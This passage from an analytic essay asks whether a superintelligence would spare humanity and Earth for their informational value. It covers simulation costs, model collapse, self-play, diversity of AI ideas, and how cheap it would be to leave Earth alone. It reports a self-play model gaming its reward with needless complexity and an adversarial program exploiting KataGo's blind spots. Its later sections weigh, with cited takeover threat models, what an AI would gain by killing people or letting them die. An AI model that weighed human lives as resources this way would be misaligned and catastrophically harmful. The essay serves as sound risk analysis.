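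Wolfram is more hopeful about prediction than Dekan's use of his work suggests. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, he argues that science is possible despite so much irreducibility because irreducible systems always contain pockets where shortcuts work. In an interview with Reason, *Stephen Wolfram on the Powerful Unpredictability of AI*, he says language models have shown that language is easier to predict than people thought. This weakens the case that an AI would keep humans for their conversation.

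Dekan replies that averages miss the rare events that change history. A coarse model of the world economy may work well until somebody has an unexpected idea. This is true, but watching the real world is a slow way to learn about rare events. Nobody used a nuclear weapon in war between 1946 and 2025. If the risk was the same each year, an observer can say only that it was probably at most 3.7% a year, because a risk that high would still have left a 5% chance of 80 years without nuclear use. Ten thousand good simulations of the same period would give a far more precise answer.

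The physicist John Bell, whom Palmer quotes, pointed out that the real world happens only once, so nobody can repeat an experiment and change just one variable, but a theorist can calculate what would follow from any starting point. An AI that wanted to understand why things happen would therefore have a strong reason to want simulations, even if it also kept the original.

### The digits of pi

A commenter on Dekan's post objects that his argument proves too much. The digits of pi never end, so by Dekan's reasoning, an AI that wanted to learn as much as possible should build ever larger computers to calculate more of them, and it could use the atoms in human bodies to do so. An endless source of new facts is not necessarily worth the resources it takes.

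Dekan answers that an AI must value learning about increasingly complex things to become superintelligent, so it would rather study humanity than pi. The distinction is reasonable, because a short program generates all of pi's digits, and an AI that has the program learns little from seeing a few more. But Dekan gives no evidence that a superintelligence must have this preference. His answer also means that humanity is protected only if it keeps offering more worth learning than the AI's other subjects do, which is much harder to show than that humanity is impossible to predict.

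### How much computing would it take?

The resources a simulation needs depend greatly on its level of detail. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander expects a curious AI to use mostly crude simulations, and he compares the simulated people to the citizens of the computer game SimCity, who have little more than preferences about traffic. Suppose an AI simulated ten billion such people for a century, using a million operations per person for each simulated second. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second (roughly what today's AI chips can do), would finish in about four days.

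Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, estimates the computation needed to simulate the entire mental history of humanity. He puts the computing power of a human brain at between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second, multiplies this by 100 billion people living for an average of 50 years, and gets a total of 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. (The factors he lists multiply to about ten times more, but this doesn't affect his conclusion.) He also cites a rough estimate that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10⁴² operations per second. Even with the higher total, such a computer could simulate every human mind that has ever existed in about 15 millionths of a second.

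Even if Bostrom underestimated the computation needed to simulate a brain by a factor of ten billion, because the chemistry inside each cell turned out to matter, the same computer would need only about 42 hours.

The simulation Bostrom describes saves a great deal of computing on the surroundings by showing its inhabitants only what they would notice. It can leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior and fill in the view through a microscope when somebody looks. This would work for an AI studying people but not for one studying soil, because the simulation could fill in only what the AI already knew about soil.

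*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) estimates the computing power needed to re-run the evolution of nervous systems. The estimate starts with 10¹⁹ insects, gives each as many neurons as a fruit fly, and adds a factor of ten for all other animals, for a total of 10²⁵ neurons. A very simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 operations per second, a realistic model of its electrical activity needs 1.2 million, and more detailed models need thousands of times more than that. Simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. At the high end of that range, a planet-sized computer would need about a century to finish the simulation.

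These figures cover only neurons. Shulman and Bostrom say that simulating the environment with complete microphysical accuracy would be utterly infeasible. They doubt that evolving intelligence would require it, but an AI that wanted new facts about chemistry or disease might need much of that detail. Re-running evolution would also produce different animals from the ones on Earth.

*An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere* (Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell, 2015) puts the total at about 5 × 10³⁷ letters of DNA, or 10³⁸ bits, and calculates that storing it would take 10²¹ of the largest supercomputers of the time. The estimate includes every copy of every genome, on the grounds that even identical organisms interact with different neighbours. The total is about five billion trillion times the size of a library with one genome per species, so an AI that could easily store such a library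 still couldn't keep track of every organism.

Cells read DNA letter by letter. If they read all of it at once, at 30 letters a second, they would read about 10³⁹ letters per second, based on Landenmark and colleagues' total, although the true rate is probably much lower. The table assumes that simulating the chemistry around each letter takes 1,000 operations. For the human body, it assumes 7 × 10²⁷ atoms and 1,000 operations to simulate each atom for a millionth of a billionth of a second, about the time step chemists use to simulate molecules.

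| What the AI simulates | Operations (high estimate) | Time on a planet-sized computer |
|---|---|---|
| Ten billion very simple people for a century | 3 × 10²⁵ | Almost none |
| Every human brain in history | 1.5 × 10³⁷ | 15 millionths of a second |
| Every animal's neurons for a billion years | 3 × 10⁵¹ | 100 years |
| The reading of all DNA on Earth for a year | 5 × 10⁴⁹ | 19 months |
| One human body, atom by atom, for a year | 2 × 10⁵³ | 7,000 years |

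In the last two rows, the original uses less matter and energy than a simulation of it would. A planet-sized computer couldn't keep up with the biosphere's use of DNA, although all living things together weigh less than a billionth as much as a planet. It would also fall far behind a single human body, which runs on about 100 watts.

The optimists' argument is therefore stronger for the biosphere than for people. They mostly hope an AI will value people's thoughts, conversation and culture, which probably depend on the activity of neurons. That activity is much easier to simulate than the biosphere's chemistry. An AI that needed to know how an unfamiliar fungus affects a tree would do better to watch a real fungus and a real tree, though it could do so in a greenhouse rather than in the wild.

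Bostrom points out that simulated people might be conscious if the simulation copied the workings of their brains in enough detail. Dekan adds that switching off the simulation would then amount to killing them, although this would deter an AI only if it cared whether they died.

### Simulated people today

To simulate the original, an AI needs to know what to compute as well as have enough computing power. Current AI systems already imitate particular people, and their mistakes show what a simulation can miss.

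In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues built AI agents from two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. Each agent was a language model given the transcript of one person's interview and instructed to answer questions as that person would. On a standard social survey, the agents gave the same answers as the people they were modeled on 69% of the time. When the people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers only 81% of the time, so the agents were 85% as accurate as the people were at reproducing their own answers.

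Marcel Binz and colleagues trained a language model called Centaur to imitate people's choices in psychology experiments (*Nature*, 2025). The training data contained more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than psychologists' specialised models in almost every experiment. But predicting a person's next choice from their real earlier choices is easier than simulating all their choices from the start. When Sabrina Namazova and colleagues had Centaur generate whole sequences of choices by itself, its behaviour differed systematically from that of real participants.

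Results for "digital twins", AI copies of individuals, have been less impressive than Park's. In 2025, Tianyi Peng and colleagues ran 19 studies on people and on twins built from each person's answers to hundreds of earlier questions. The twins' answers were about 75% accurate, but so were those of simulations based only on age, sex and similar facts. The twins' answers correlated with the real people's at only about 0.2. They also tended to differ less from one another than the people's did.

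The twins will probably vary too little, because a model that can't predict someone's answer exactly does best by guessing close to the average for similar people. If its best guesses have a correlation of 0.2 with the real answers, their spread (the standard deviation) will be only 20% of the real spread. Developers can add random variation until the twins differ as much as people do, but this doesn't make any twin more like its original.

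If an AI that valued variety judged humanity by its simulations, it would think people were more alike than they are, and so underestimate what it would lose if they were gone.

Language models have improved a lot since these studies, and a superintelligence could work from brain scans instead of questionnaires. The scores are therefore weak evidence about the limits of simulation. But Peng and colleagues could find the twins' faults only by comparing their answers with those of the real people.

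### Checking simulations against reality

The best argument for keeping the original is that a simulation contains its designer's mistakes, and running it more often only repeats them. An AI with ten thousand simulated histories could estimate the risk of nuclear war very precisely, but the estimate would be wrong if the simulated generals were calmer than real ones. To find and correct such errors, the AI would have to calibrate the simulation, which means adjusting it until its results agree with observations of real people.

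A commenter on Dekan's post accepts this, but adds that the AI would stop needing humans once it had calibrated its simulations. Dekan doubts that it could ever calibrate them without humanity to observe. They disagree largely about how many tests the AI needs and how quickly it can get them.

A superintelligence could test a simulation's predictions about individuals against what living people actually do. If the simulation passes 3,000 independent tests without an error, the AI can be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in 1,000. To be equally confident of a rate below one in 10,000, it would need 30,000 tests without an error, and eight billion people could supply that many tests in moments.

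The AI wouldn't need all eight billion people, either. A random sample of 10,000 is enough to estimate how common an opinion is to within about one percentage point, however large the population. To have a 95% chance of including at least one person with a one-in-a-million trait, the AI would need about three million people, or 0.04% of humanity.

Simulations of whole societies are much harder to test. Suppose the AI wants to check whether its simulated civilisations have a certain kind of financial crisis as often as the real world does, and the real rate is ten per century. To measure that rate to within about 10%, it would have to observe about 100 crises over 1,000 years. Measuring it to within 1% would take 100,000 years. Three million people on an island couldn't stand in for the rest of the world, because the crises depend on how billions of people trade with one another. Calibration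 could therefore give an AI a reason to keep a large, functioning civilisation for a very long time.

However, the AI would have to care about the answer. If it had no further dealings with human economies, it would hardly matter whether its simulations correctly showed how often crises occur in them. The commenter suggests a more lasting use, predicting other AIs that it might meet in space and the civilisations that built them. Human history would be the AI's best-documented example of such a civilisation, but still only one example, and much of what it could teach has already happened.

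The AI could also speed up the tests. The same commenter imagines "physical simulations", in which real people live on thousands of planets under partly fake skies, as in the film *The Truman Show*. With 1,000 such planets, the AI would see 100 crises in a year. It would keep humans alive and even multiply them, but it would presumably choose their circumstances to suit its experiments.

The strongest version of the calibration argument relies on questions that nobody has thought of yet. A simulation that has passed every test so far may still fail in new circumstances that the AI can't list in advance. This applies especially to ecosystems, because a simulation would have to leave out most of their chemistry, which could easily include something that mattered later. An AI that took this risk seriously would have most reason to keep the cultures and ecosystems that its simulations predicted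 worst, and less reason to keep each one as the simulations improved.

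## Could a superintelligence produce its own novelty?

A superintelligence might not need the living world for new ideas, because it could generate and test them by computation (internal search). A commenter on Dekan's post *AI Needs Us?* argues that the most interesting things are those created to be interesting. Nobody designed humans, rocks or stars for that purpose, so a superintelligence could make something more interesting than any of them if it tried.

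*Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, another page on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, applies the same reasoning to advice. Even if a superintelligence benefited from hearing different perspectives, it could design AI minds that were far more diverse than humans and used much less energy.

Selection gives designed things their advantage. Suppose interestingness follows a bell curve, and an AI generates a million candidates at random and keeps the most interesting one. On average, that one will be about 4.9 standard deviations more interesting than a typical candidate. Evolution also selects, but for survival and reproduction, so a beetle might be no more interesting than a candidate picked at random.

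The opposing argument is that a closed system can only recycle its own assumptions. The AI has to judge its million candidates by its own idea of what is interesting, and it can't generate anything that it has no way to represent. Information theory supports part of this. Let W be the state of the world, D the data an AI holds about it, and Y anything the AI computes from D, with the help of random numbers if it likes. Then

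I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; D)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another on average. Thinking can't add to what the data reveal about the world. An AI with recordings of a thousand species of frog could compose a billion new frog calls, but these would tell it nothing about an unrecorded frog that the recordings didn't already imply.

The inequality doesn't stop an AI from working out the consequences of what it knows. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, but finding those moves takes an enormous amount of computing. A closed system can therefore produce new theorems, designs and strategies, but not new facts about the world.

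### Learning from its own output

The best-known evidence for dependence on outside data is model collapse, which Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, demonstrate with a simple loop:

1. Train a model on real data.
2. Have the model generate a new dataset.
3. Train the next model on the generated data, and repeat.

The models first lose the rare parts of the original data. In later generations their outputs vary much less and barely resemble the original.

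The main cause is that every dataset is finite. Suppose an unusual idiom appears in one text in 1,000, and each model learns from 1,000 texts by the previous one. Even if every model copies the frequencies perfectly, there is a 37% chance that the first batch doesn't contain the idiom, and then no later model can learn it. After ten generations, the chance that it has gone is about 84%. An idiom that appears in half of the texts would probably still appear in 40% to 60% of them. (Errors also build up when a model is too simple for the data, or when training doesn't find the best fit.)

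Shumailov and colleagues tested this on a small language model and Wikipedia articles. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model chooses between at each step, so lower is better. The model trained on real articles scored 34. Later generations trained only on generated text scored 20 to 28 points worse. When each generation was also trained on a random 10% of the real articles, performance fell only slightly.

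Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) questioned the third step of the loop in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, because developers don't normally delete their old data. They trained language models on a collection of children's stories and then on stories generated by earlier models. The models got steadily worse when the new stories replaced the old ones each time, but not when the new stories were added to the old ones, and some then improved slightly. Replacing the originals with ever larger sets of generated stories still caused a decline, so keeping the originals helped and extra volume alone was not enough.

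They also analysed a simple mathematical model in which each generation fits a straight-line relationship to the previous generation's output. Their formulas give these errors:

| What each generation learns from | Error after 100 generations (first model = 1) |
|---|---|
| Only the latest output | 100 |
| Only generated data, but more of it each time | About 5.2 |
| The original data and all output so far | At most 1.6 |

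In the last row the error never exceeds about 1.64, however many generations follow.

Keeping the original data didn't preserve everything, though. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image generators on photographs of faces, the models that kept the original photographs in their training data still got slowly worse. The faces they generated varied in major ways, such as gender, but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses.

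Later work has mostly confirmed this picture. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, found eight definitions of model collapse in the literature. They think the catastrophic versions are unlikely under realistic conditions but expect models to lose some rare data. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is inevitable when generated data completely replace real data, and argues that keeping even 1% real data makes a qualitative difference.

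*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) is more pessimistic. It finds that model collapse persists in mixed data unless the generated share shrinks towards zero. The two sides partly measure different things. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether the error stays bounded over many generations, while *Strong Model Collapse* compares it with the error from real data alone, which can be lower even when the error is bounded.

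The remedy for model collapse is an archive of the original data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' models needed the original stories, but no new ones from the same source. Model collapse therefore gives a superintelligence a strong reason to keep its records of humans and forests. It gives a reason to keep the humans and forests themselves only for what those records leave out or what has changed since the records were made.

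### A judge instead of an archive

A model can also avoid collapse if something reliable checks its output. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it 40 times on its own images. The images degraded badly without checks, but when a verifier rejected poor ones, they came to look about as good as those from a generator trained on 60,000 real digits.

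The improvement came from information in the verifier. Yi and colleagues prove, for a simple statistical model, that repeated retraining pulls the generator towards what the verifier accepts as correct. If the verifier is biased, the early gains stop and can reverse. So a closed system can improve a great deal, but its verifier limits how much.

The rules of a board game determine the result of every game without error. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, with no human games to study. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (Silver et al., 2018) reports that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

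Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, extended self-play to language models. One model invents programming puzzles and then tries to solve them, and a computer runs the code to check the answers. The reward for inventing a puzzle is

1 − (the share of attempts that succeed)

except that the model gets nothing for a puzzle it always solves or never solves. A puzzle it solves once in eight tries therefore earns 0.875. Like Schmidhuber's curious agent, the model gets no reward for what it has mastered or finds hopeless.

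The resulting models scored an average of 1.8 percentage points higher across mathematics and coding than earlier models that had learned from tens of thousands of human-written examples. Zhao and colleagues chose this approach partly because they think a superintelligence might learn little from human-written tasks. Although this training used no human-written puzzles, the models had already learned from a vast amount of human text.

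Self-play with language models also tends to stall. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to invent mathematical statements and another to prove them. Over long runs, the inventor learned to earn its reward with needlessly complicated statements that did little to improve the prover. By the end, more than 80% of them had the form "either this or that is true".

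Bailey and colleagues fixed this with a third copy of the model, which scored each invented statement for clarity and for relevance to a problem the prover hadn't solved. After 200 rounds, their model could solve more problems than one almost 100 times its size that had four attempts at each. This is good evidence that a system can correct its own drift, but this system wasn't closed, because it worked towards 3,323 target problems from an outside collection, and the researchers read the invented statements and adjusted the third copy's instructions whenever they saw a flaw.

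The stalling may come from the lack of a good judge. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) suggests that self-play loses variety in language because ordinary questions can't be checked against anything like the rules of a game. It kept the questions varied by randomly blocking some of the questioner's words, and the larger of its two solvers gained 4.4 points on average. The extra variety came from random numbers, which any computer can supply. Surface variety isn't enough, however, because questions can look different but keep exercising the same reasoning skills, as *R-Diverse* (2026) describes in self-play systems.

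Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve keeps a varied population of computer programs, uses a language model to suggest changes to them, and scores each new version automatically. Novikov and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that the system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49, the first improvement in 56 years. They also tested it on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%.

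People chose AlphaEvolve's problems and wrote the scoring programs, but a superintelligence could do both itself. Physical tests would be harder to replace. For example, researchers had to build the AI-designed virus genomes to find out which ones worked. Such tests require a laboratory, but not necessarily natural ecosystems like rainforests.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

Mathematics is where AI has gone furthest in producing new ideas. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow could "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that it can. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that 10,000 AI agents found the proof under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*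 (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents took about 88 hours and that a version a computer could check took another 17.

Whether the agents did this without outside ideas is disputed. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had worked on related problems for almost a year, with a lot of help from AI, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. According to Buckmaster's statement, which Willison quotes, OpenAI eventually agreed that it sent its first prompt after hearing about their work. Buckmaster had put all the project's drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. He asked whether the model had trained on the drafts or had access to them, and OpenAI told him the model didn't look up user data. He says he asked again about training and got no answer. Scientific American reports that OpenAI denies all the allegations.

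If the agents did use Buckmaster and Alpöge's method, then the most impressive feat of machine creativity so far depended on an idea the agents didn't come up with. But Buckmaster and Alpöge were relying heavily on AI, so it isn't clear how much of the idea was human.

Even on OpenAI's account, the agents benefited from outside information. OpenAI says it launched the effort after hearing rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. Such rumours are useful even if they contain no mathematics, because they show that a search is likely to succeed. Without them, OpenAI might have started later or worked on something else, though its agents could presumably still have found the same proof.

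The dates give some support to the case for collaboration between people and AI. OpenAI says it began its effort with 10,000 agents on 1 September, more than two weeks after Buckmaster and Alpöge, working with AI, made their breakthrough on related problems. But once they started, the agents needed less than four days, so the dates don't show that the agents couldn't have made that breakthrough too.

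Models have more trouble teaching themselves when nothing can strictly check their answers. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, notes that one model can grade another's answers instead, but the rewards are then limited by the grader's competence. A model that preferred its own output to better work by humans would act much like a biased verifier in Yi and colleagues' theory.

AI agents can test a mathematical argument with a proof checker, but there is no similar tool for judging which research findings matter. A superintelligence would presumably be an excellent judge of research, so this is mainly a problem for earlier AI systems, which may still have a lot to gain from people.

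### How alike are different AIs' ideas?

Consulting many AIs would give a superintelligence variety only if they think differently. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 language models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a metaphor. They scored the similarity of the answers on a scale where unrelated answers get 0.1 to 0.2 and identical ones get 1. When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some models from different companies used the same phrases to advertise an imaginary phone case.

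In their main example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. They report that the answers fell into two visible groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated this with 15 newer models. They found one dominant idea and many rare ones, with a river in 80.5% of the answers and a weaver in 13.6%. They also argue that any two sensible answers to the same request will look alike. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs that expressed different ideas still had a similarity above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the effect is real but smaller than it first appeared.

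Nobody has shown that people would do better, and the river is among the oldest human metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that AI had written most of what they received. If people increasingly get their ideas from AIs, they will become less useful to an AI as a source of ideas unlike its own.

When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to answer as a poet known for startling imagery, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, so much of the added variety may have been in the wording.

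Today's models resemble one another partly because they learn from similar data by similar methods. A superintelligence could train its advisers on different data, or evolve them separately, if it thought the variety was worth the effort.

A result from cybernetics, the study of control, explains why it might. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), W. Ross Ashby proved that a controller needs enough different responses to deal with the disturbances it faces. If each response gives a different outcome for every disturbance, then

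number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

Under Ashby's law of requisite variety, a controller with 20 responses to 100 disturbances will get at least five different outcomes, and it needs 100 responses to get the same outcome every time. An AI with too few responses will therefore lose control of some situations, however clever it is. But the law applies wherever the responses come from. The AI could calculate them, generate them at random and test them, or copy them from organisms such as beetles. It could also reduce the number of disturbances, which might mean removing the people and ecosystems that cause them.

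### Could much weaker minds still help?

The most famous argument for including weaker minds is a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), they imagine problem solvers who take turns improving a solution. Each works on it until stuck, then hands it to the next, and the group stops when nobody can improve it further.

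Suppose there are four solutions, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4. Ann can get from 1 or 2 to 3 but can't improve on 3. Bob can get from 3 to 4 but makes no progress from 1 or 2. From a random starting point, Ann reaches 3.25 on average and Bob only 2.75. A team of ten Anns still averages 3.25, because they all get stuck at 3. Ann and Bob together always reach 4.

Hong and Page's theorem generalises this. Its main assumptions are:

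- All the solvers agree on which solutions are better, and none ever makes a solution worse.
- No solver can reach the best solution from every starting point.
- Wherever a group might get stuck short of the best solution, some available solver can improve on it.
- One type of solver is better on average than all the others.

If the pool is large enough, a random group will then beat a group of the individually best solvers. The proof works because such a pool contains many copies of the best type, so the "best" group consists entirely of copies. The random group is large enough to include, for every sticking point, a solver who can get past it.

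In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson objects that the theorem is trivial because its assumptions nearly contain its conclusion. She also argues that the computer experiments in Hong and Page's paper show the benefits of randomness, not diversity. In those experiments, random teams of ten scored about 94.5 out of 100, and teams of the ten best solvers scored about 92.6. Daniel Singer's reply, *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019), defends the original interpretation.

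For a superintelligence, the third assumption matters most. Bob is useful because he can improve the one solution where Ann gets stuck, so a weak solver can in principle help a strong one. But as Ann gets better, she gets stuck less often and on harder problems. If she is a superintelligence, few humans are likely to find an improvement where she can't. The theorem is also mainly an argument against using ten copies of the same solver, which a superintelligence could avoid by building ten different AIs.

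Weaker minds add even less when the task is to estimate something. Suppose a million AIs estimate the same quantity, and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging all their answers only halves the typical squared error, so the million AIs are worth just two independent ones. Now add one person whose errors are independent of the AIs' and give each source its best weight:

| Person's typical error, compared with one AI's | Reduction in the remaining squared error |
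|---|---|
| The same | 33% |
| 10 times as large | 0.5% |
| 1,000 times as large | 0.00005% |

More people would help only until the errors they share outweigh the ones that cancel out. Adding one AI that was as accurate as the others but made independent errors would give the full 33%.

These calculations assume that the AI knows how much weight to give each source. In practice, a weaker partner can make the result worse. The *If Anyone Builds It* page notes that a human and an AI playing chess together do better than the human alone but worse than the AI alone, and that doctors who combine their knowledge with an AI's often make worse diagnoses than the AI alone. An AI might also make the opposite mistake and prefer its own output to better human work. A superintelligence that did this could keep humans for their ideas but fail to use the good ones.

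The best evidence that a weaker mind can still matter comes from Go. KataGo, a program that learned mainly by playing itself, is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang and colleagues trained another program specifically to beat it. That program won more than 97% of its games without playing Go well, by creating positions in which KataGo misjudged large groups of stones that were about to be captured. Millions of games against itself had not corrected this serious weakness in KataGo, and a human expert on the team learned to win by exploiting it too.

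A superintelligence might have blind spots, which would give it good reason to want outsiders who could find them. These outsiders could be other programs. A program built to find blind spots in the Go program KataGo found some that people had missed in years of playing against such programs. A superintelligence could build similar challengers, and would need humans for this only if they noticed things that its challengers missed.

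## Would the low cost of sparing Earth settle the matter?

Earth is so small compared with everything else in space that a superintelligence might lose almost nothing by sparing it. Even if it had little left to learn from living things, that information could still be worth more to it than the planet's matter and energy. Musk relied on this comparison when he said that eliminating humanity would yield only a few extra robots.

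More precisely, an AI that cared about Earth only for its information would spare it if

v > c

where v is the value of what the AI could learn from a living Earth but not from any cheaper source, and c is the value of everything else it could do with the planet. If the AI had captured all of the Sun's energy, c would look tiny. Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, or one part in 2.2 billion. If that were the whole cost, a living Earth would have to make the AI better off by only about half a billionth.

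### The billionaire's $77

Yudkowsky disputes the argument from size in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), a post on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website. He imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere). To leave a hole so that sunlight still reached Earth, the AI would have to give up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's energy. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault's wealth doesn't make him send $77 to anyone who asks. He would spend it on something he wanted, but mainly because he wanted it, not because he is rich.

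Commenters on LessWrong noted that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity, so anyone who expected him to spare a little for others would have been right. One added that humanity is asking to keep something it already has, which is a smaller request than asking for a gift. But both points rely on Arnault's human sympathies, and Yudkowsky was attacking the claim that an AI without them would leave Earth alone just because space is big.

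He also considers a lazy AI that takes only a few gigawatts. He thinks companies will want more capable AIs than that, and that training an AI to solve harder problems also trains it to be tenacious. Even a lazy AI, he adds, might build a successor that isn't lazy.

The comparison with Arnault doesn't refute the information argument, because an AI that could still learn from Earth would have a reason to want it. But Yudkowsky adds a condition that applies directly to information. Arnault would pay the $77 for a cookie only if he valued it at more than that and couldn't buy one for less elsewhere.

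Trade usually benefits both sides, but that doesn't strengthen the case for sparing Earth either. Under Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, two countries can benefit from trading even if one of them is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, trade saves the more productive country 1 hour of work out of 26 and the other country 5 out of 50. However, the law assumes that both countries go on existing. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was no longer always worth the cost of their hay. Similarly, people might have facts to trade, but an AI might gain more by using their sunlight for its own research.

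Earth intercepts about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight, and a human brain runs on about 20 watts. At the brain's efficiency, that sunlight could power research by about a million times as many minds as there are people.

But an AI with the rest of the Sun's energy might gain very little from those extra minds. Useful information also has an advantage over extra energy, because the AI can apply it everywhere. Suppose an AI uses all the Sun's energy to make paperclips. Earth's sunlight would add one paperclip for every 2.2 billion made, while a discovery that raised efficiency by one part in a billion would add more than twice as many. If the AI spread to a thousand similar stars, the discovery would be worth a thousand times as much, but Earth's sunlight would be worth the same.

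Simple enjoyment may not scale up like this. An AI that liked watching Earth might value it at some fixed number of paperclips, and would clear the planet if its resources could make more than that. The low cost of sparing Earth therefore matters most if Earth can supply discoveries that improve the AI's work elsewhere, but most facts about beetles, for example, won't help an AI make paperclips.

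### What would the AI give up?

An AI that spared Earth would give up more than sunlight. Earth holds about half the mass of the four rocky planets, and the AI's expansion would start there. The table shows how Earth's share of the AI's resources would fall as the AI spread, assuming for simplicity that the galaxy contains 100 billion systems like ours.

| How far the AI has spread | Earth's share of the energy | Earth's share of the matter in rocky planets |
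|---|---|---|
| Earth only | All of it | All of it |
| The solar system | 1 part in 2.2 billion | About half |
| The galaxy | 1 part in 2 × 10²⁰ | 1 part in 200 billion |

Earth would be a tiny fraction of the resources of an AI that had filled the galaxy, but the AI would have to start with Earth alone. Yudkowsky and Soares stress this in *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page on the *If Anyone Builds It* website. The AI could boil off the oceans to cool its computers and turn the planet's matter into probes. Sparing Earth would delay its spread through space, and galaxies are moving out of reach as the universe expands.

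A superintelligence might not need Earth's matter for long, though. *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025) describes a partial sphere that would use 1.3 × 10²³ kg of silicon to generate 4% of the Sun's power output. Venus has about 80% of Earth's mass and probably a similar composition, so it could supply that silicon several times over. The Sun also contains thousands of Earth masses of elements heavier than helium, which the AI could use if it were able to extract them.

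### How much would a delay cost?

Soares argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an AI with no interest in living things would destroy them. It could both burn the biosphere for fuel and harvest the Sun. Even if it ignored the biosphere, Earth would freeze once the AI had captured the Sun's light.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that Soares should quantify this. Christiano guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. He considered the energy in the biosphere negligible, and a rough calculation supports him. Living things contain about 1.1 trillion tonnes of dry matter. Burning it all would release about 2 × 10²² joules, as much as the Sun gives off in 50 millionths of a second.

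Christiano thought the AI's main loss from keeping Earth habitable would be time, more like a month than a year. Ryan Greenblatt (2025) reaches a similar figure in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, written for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He thinks the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year, and that AIs would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. A month's delay would lose only a minute share of the reachable galaxies, because they move out of reach over billions of years, and a billion years contains 12 billion months.

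If the AI's industry grew exponentially, sparing Earth would delay it only briefly. If it doubled every month, it would take 31 doublings, or just over two and a half years, to go from using all of Earth's sunlight to using all of the Sun's. If sparing Earth meant starting with only an eighth as much industry, the AI would be three doublings behind and finish three months later.

An AI with a rival would lose far more from the same delay. Suppose two equally powerful AIs double their industry every month and eventually divide everything in proportion to their size. If one loses a month by sparing Earth, its share falls from a half to a third. Even with a three-day delay, it would lose 1.7% of everything. Christiano considers conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover.

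Greenblatt adds that an impatient AI might refuse to wait, because a month now could matter more to it than galaxies later. Or an AI might slightly prefer to keep humans alive but never act on that preference, much as people and organisations neglect tiny priorities that would take very little effort.

### Heat and shade

An AI could also kill most living things as a side effect of its work. Christiano finds it more plausible that rapid industrialisation would wreck the climate than that a Dyson sphere would freeze the planet.

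People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts. Suppose an AI's industry on Earth started at that level, ran on fusion and doubled every month. After six or seven months, its waste heat would warm the planet about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. After 13 months, it would give off as much heat as Earth receives from the Sun. To spare living things, the AI would have to move most of its industry into space within the first year.

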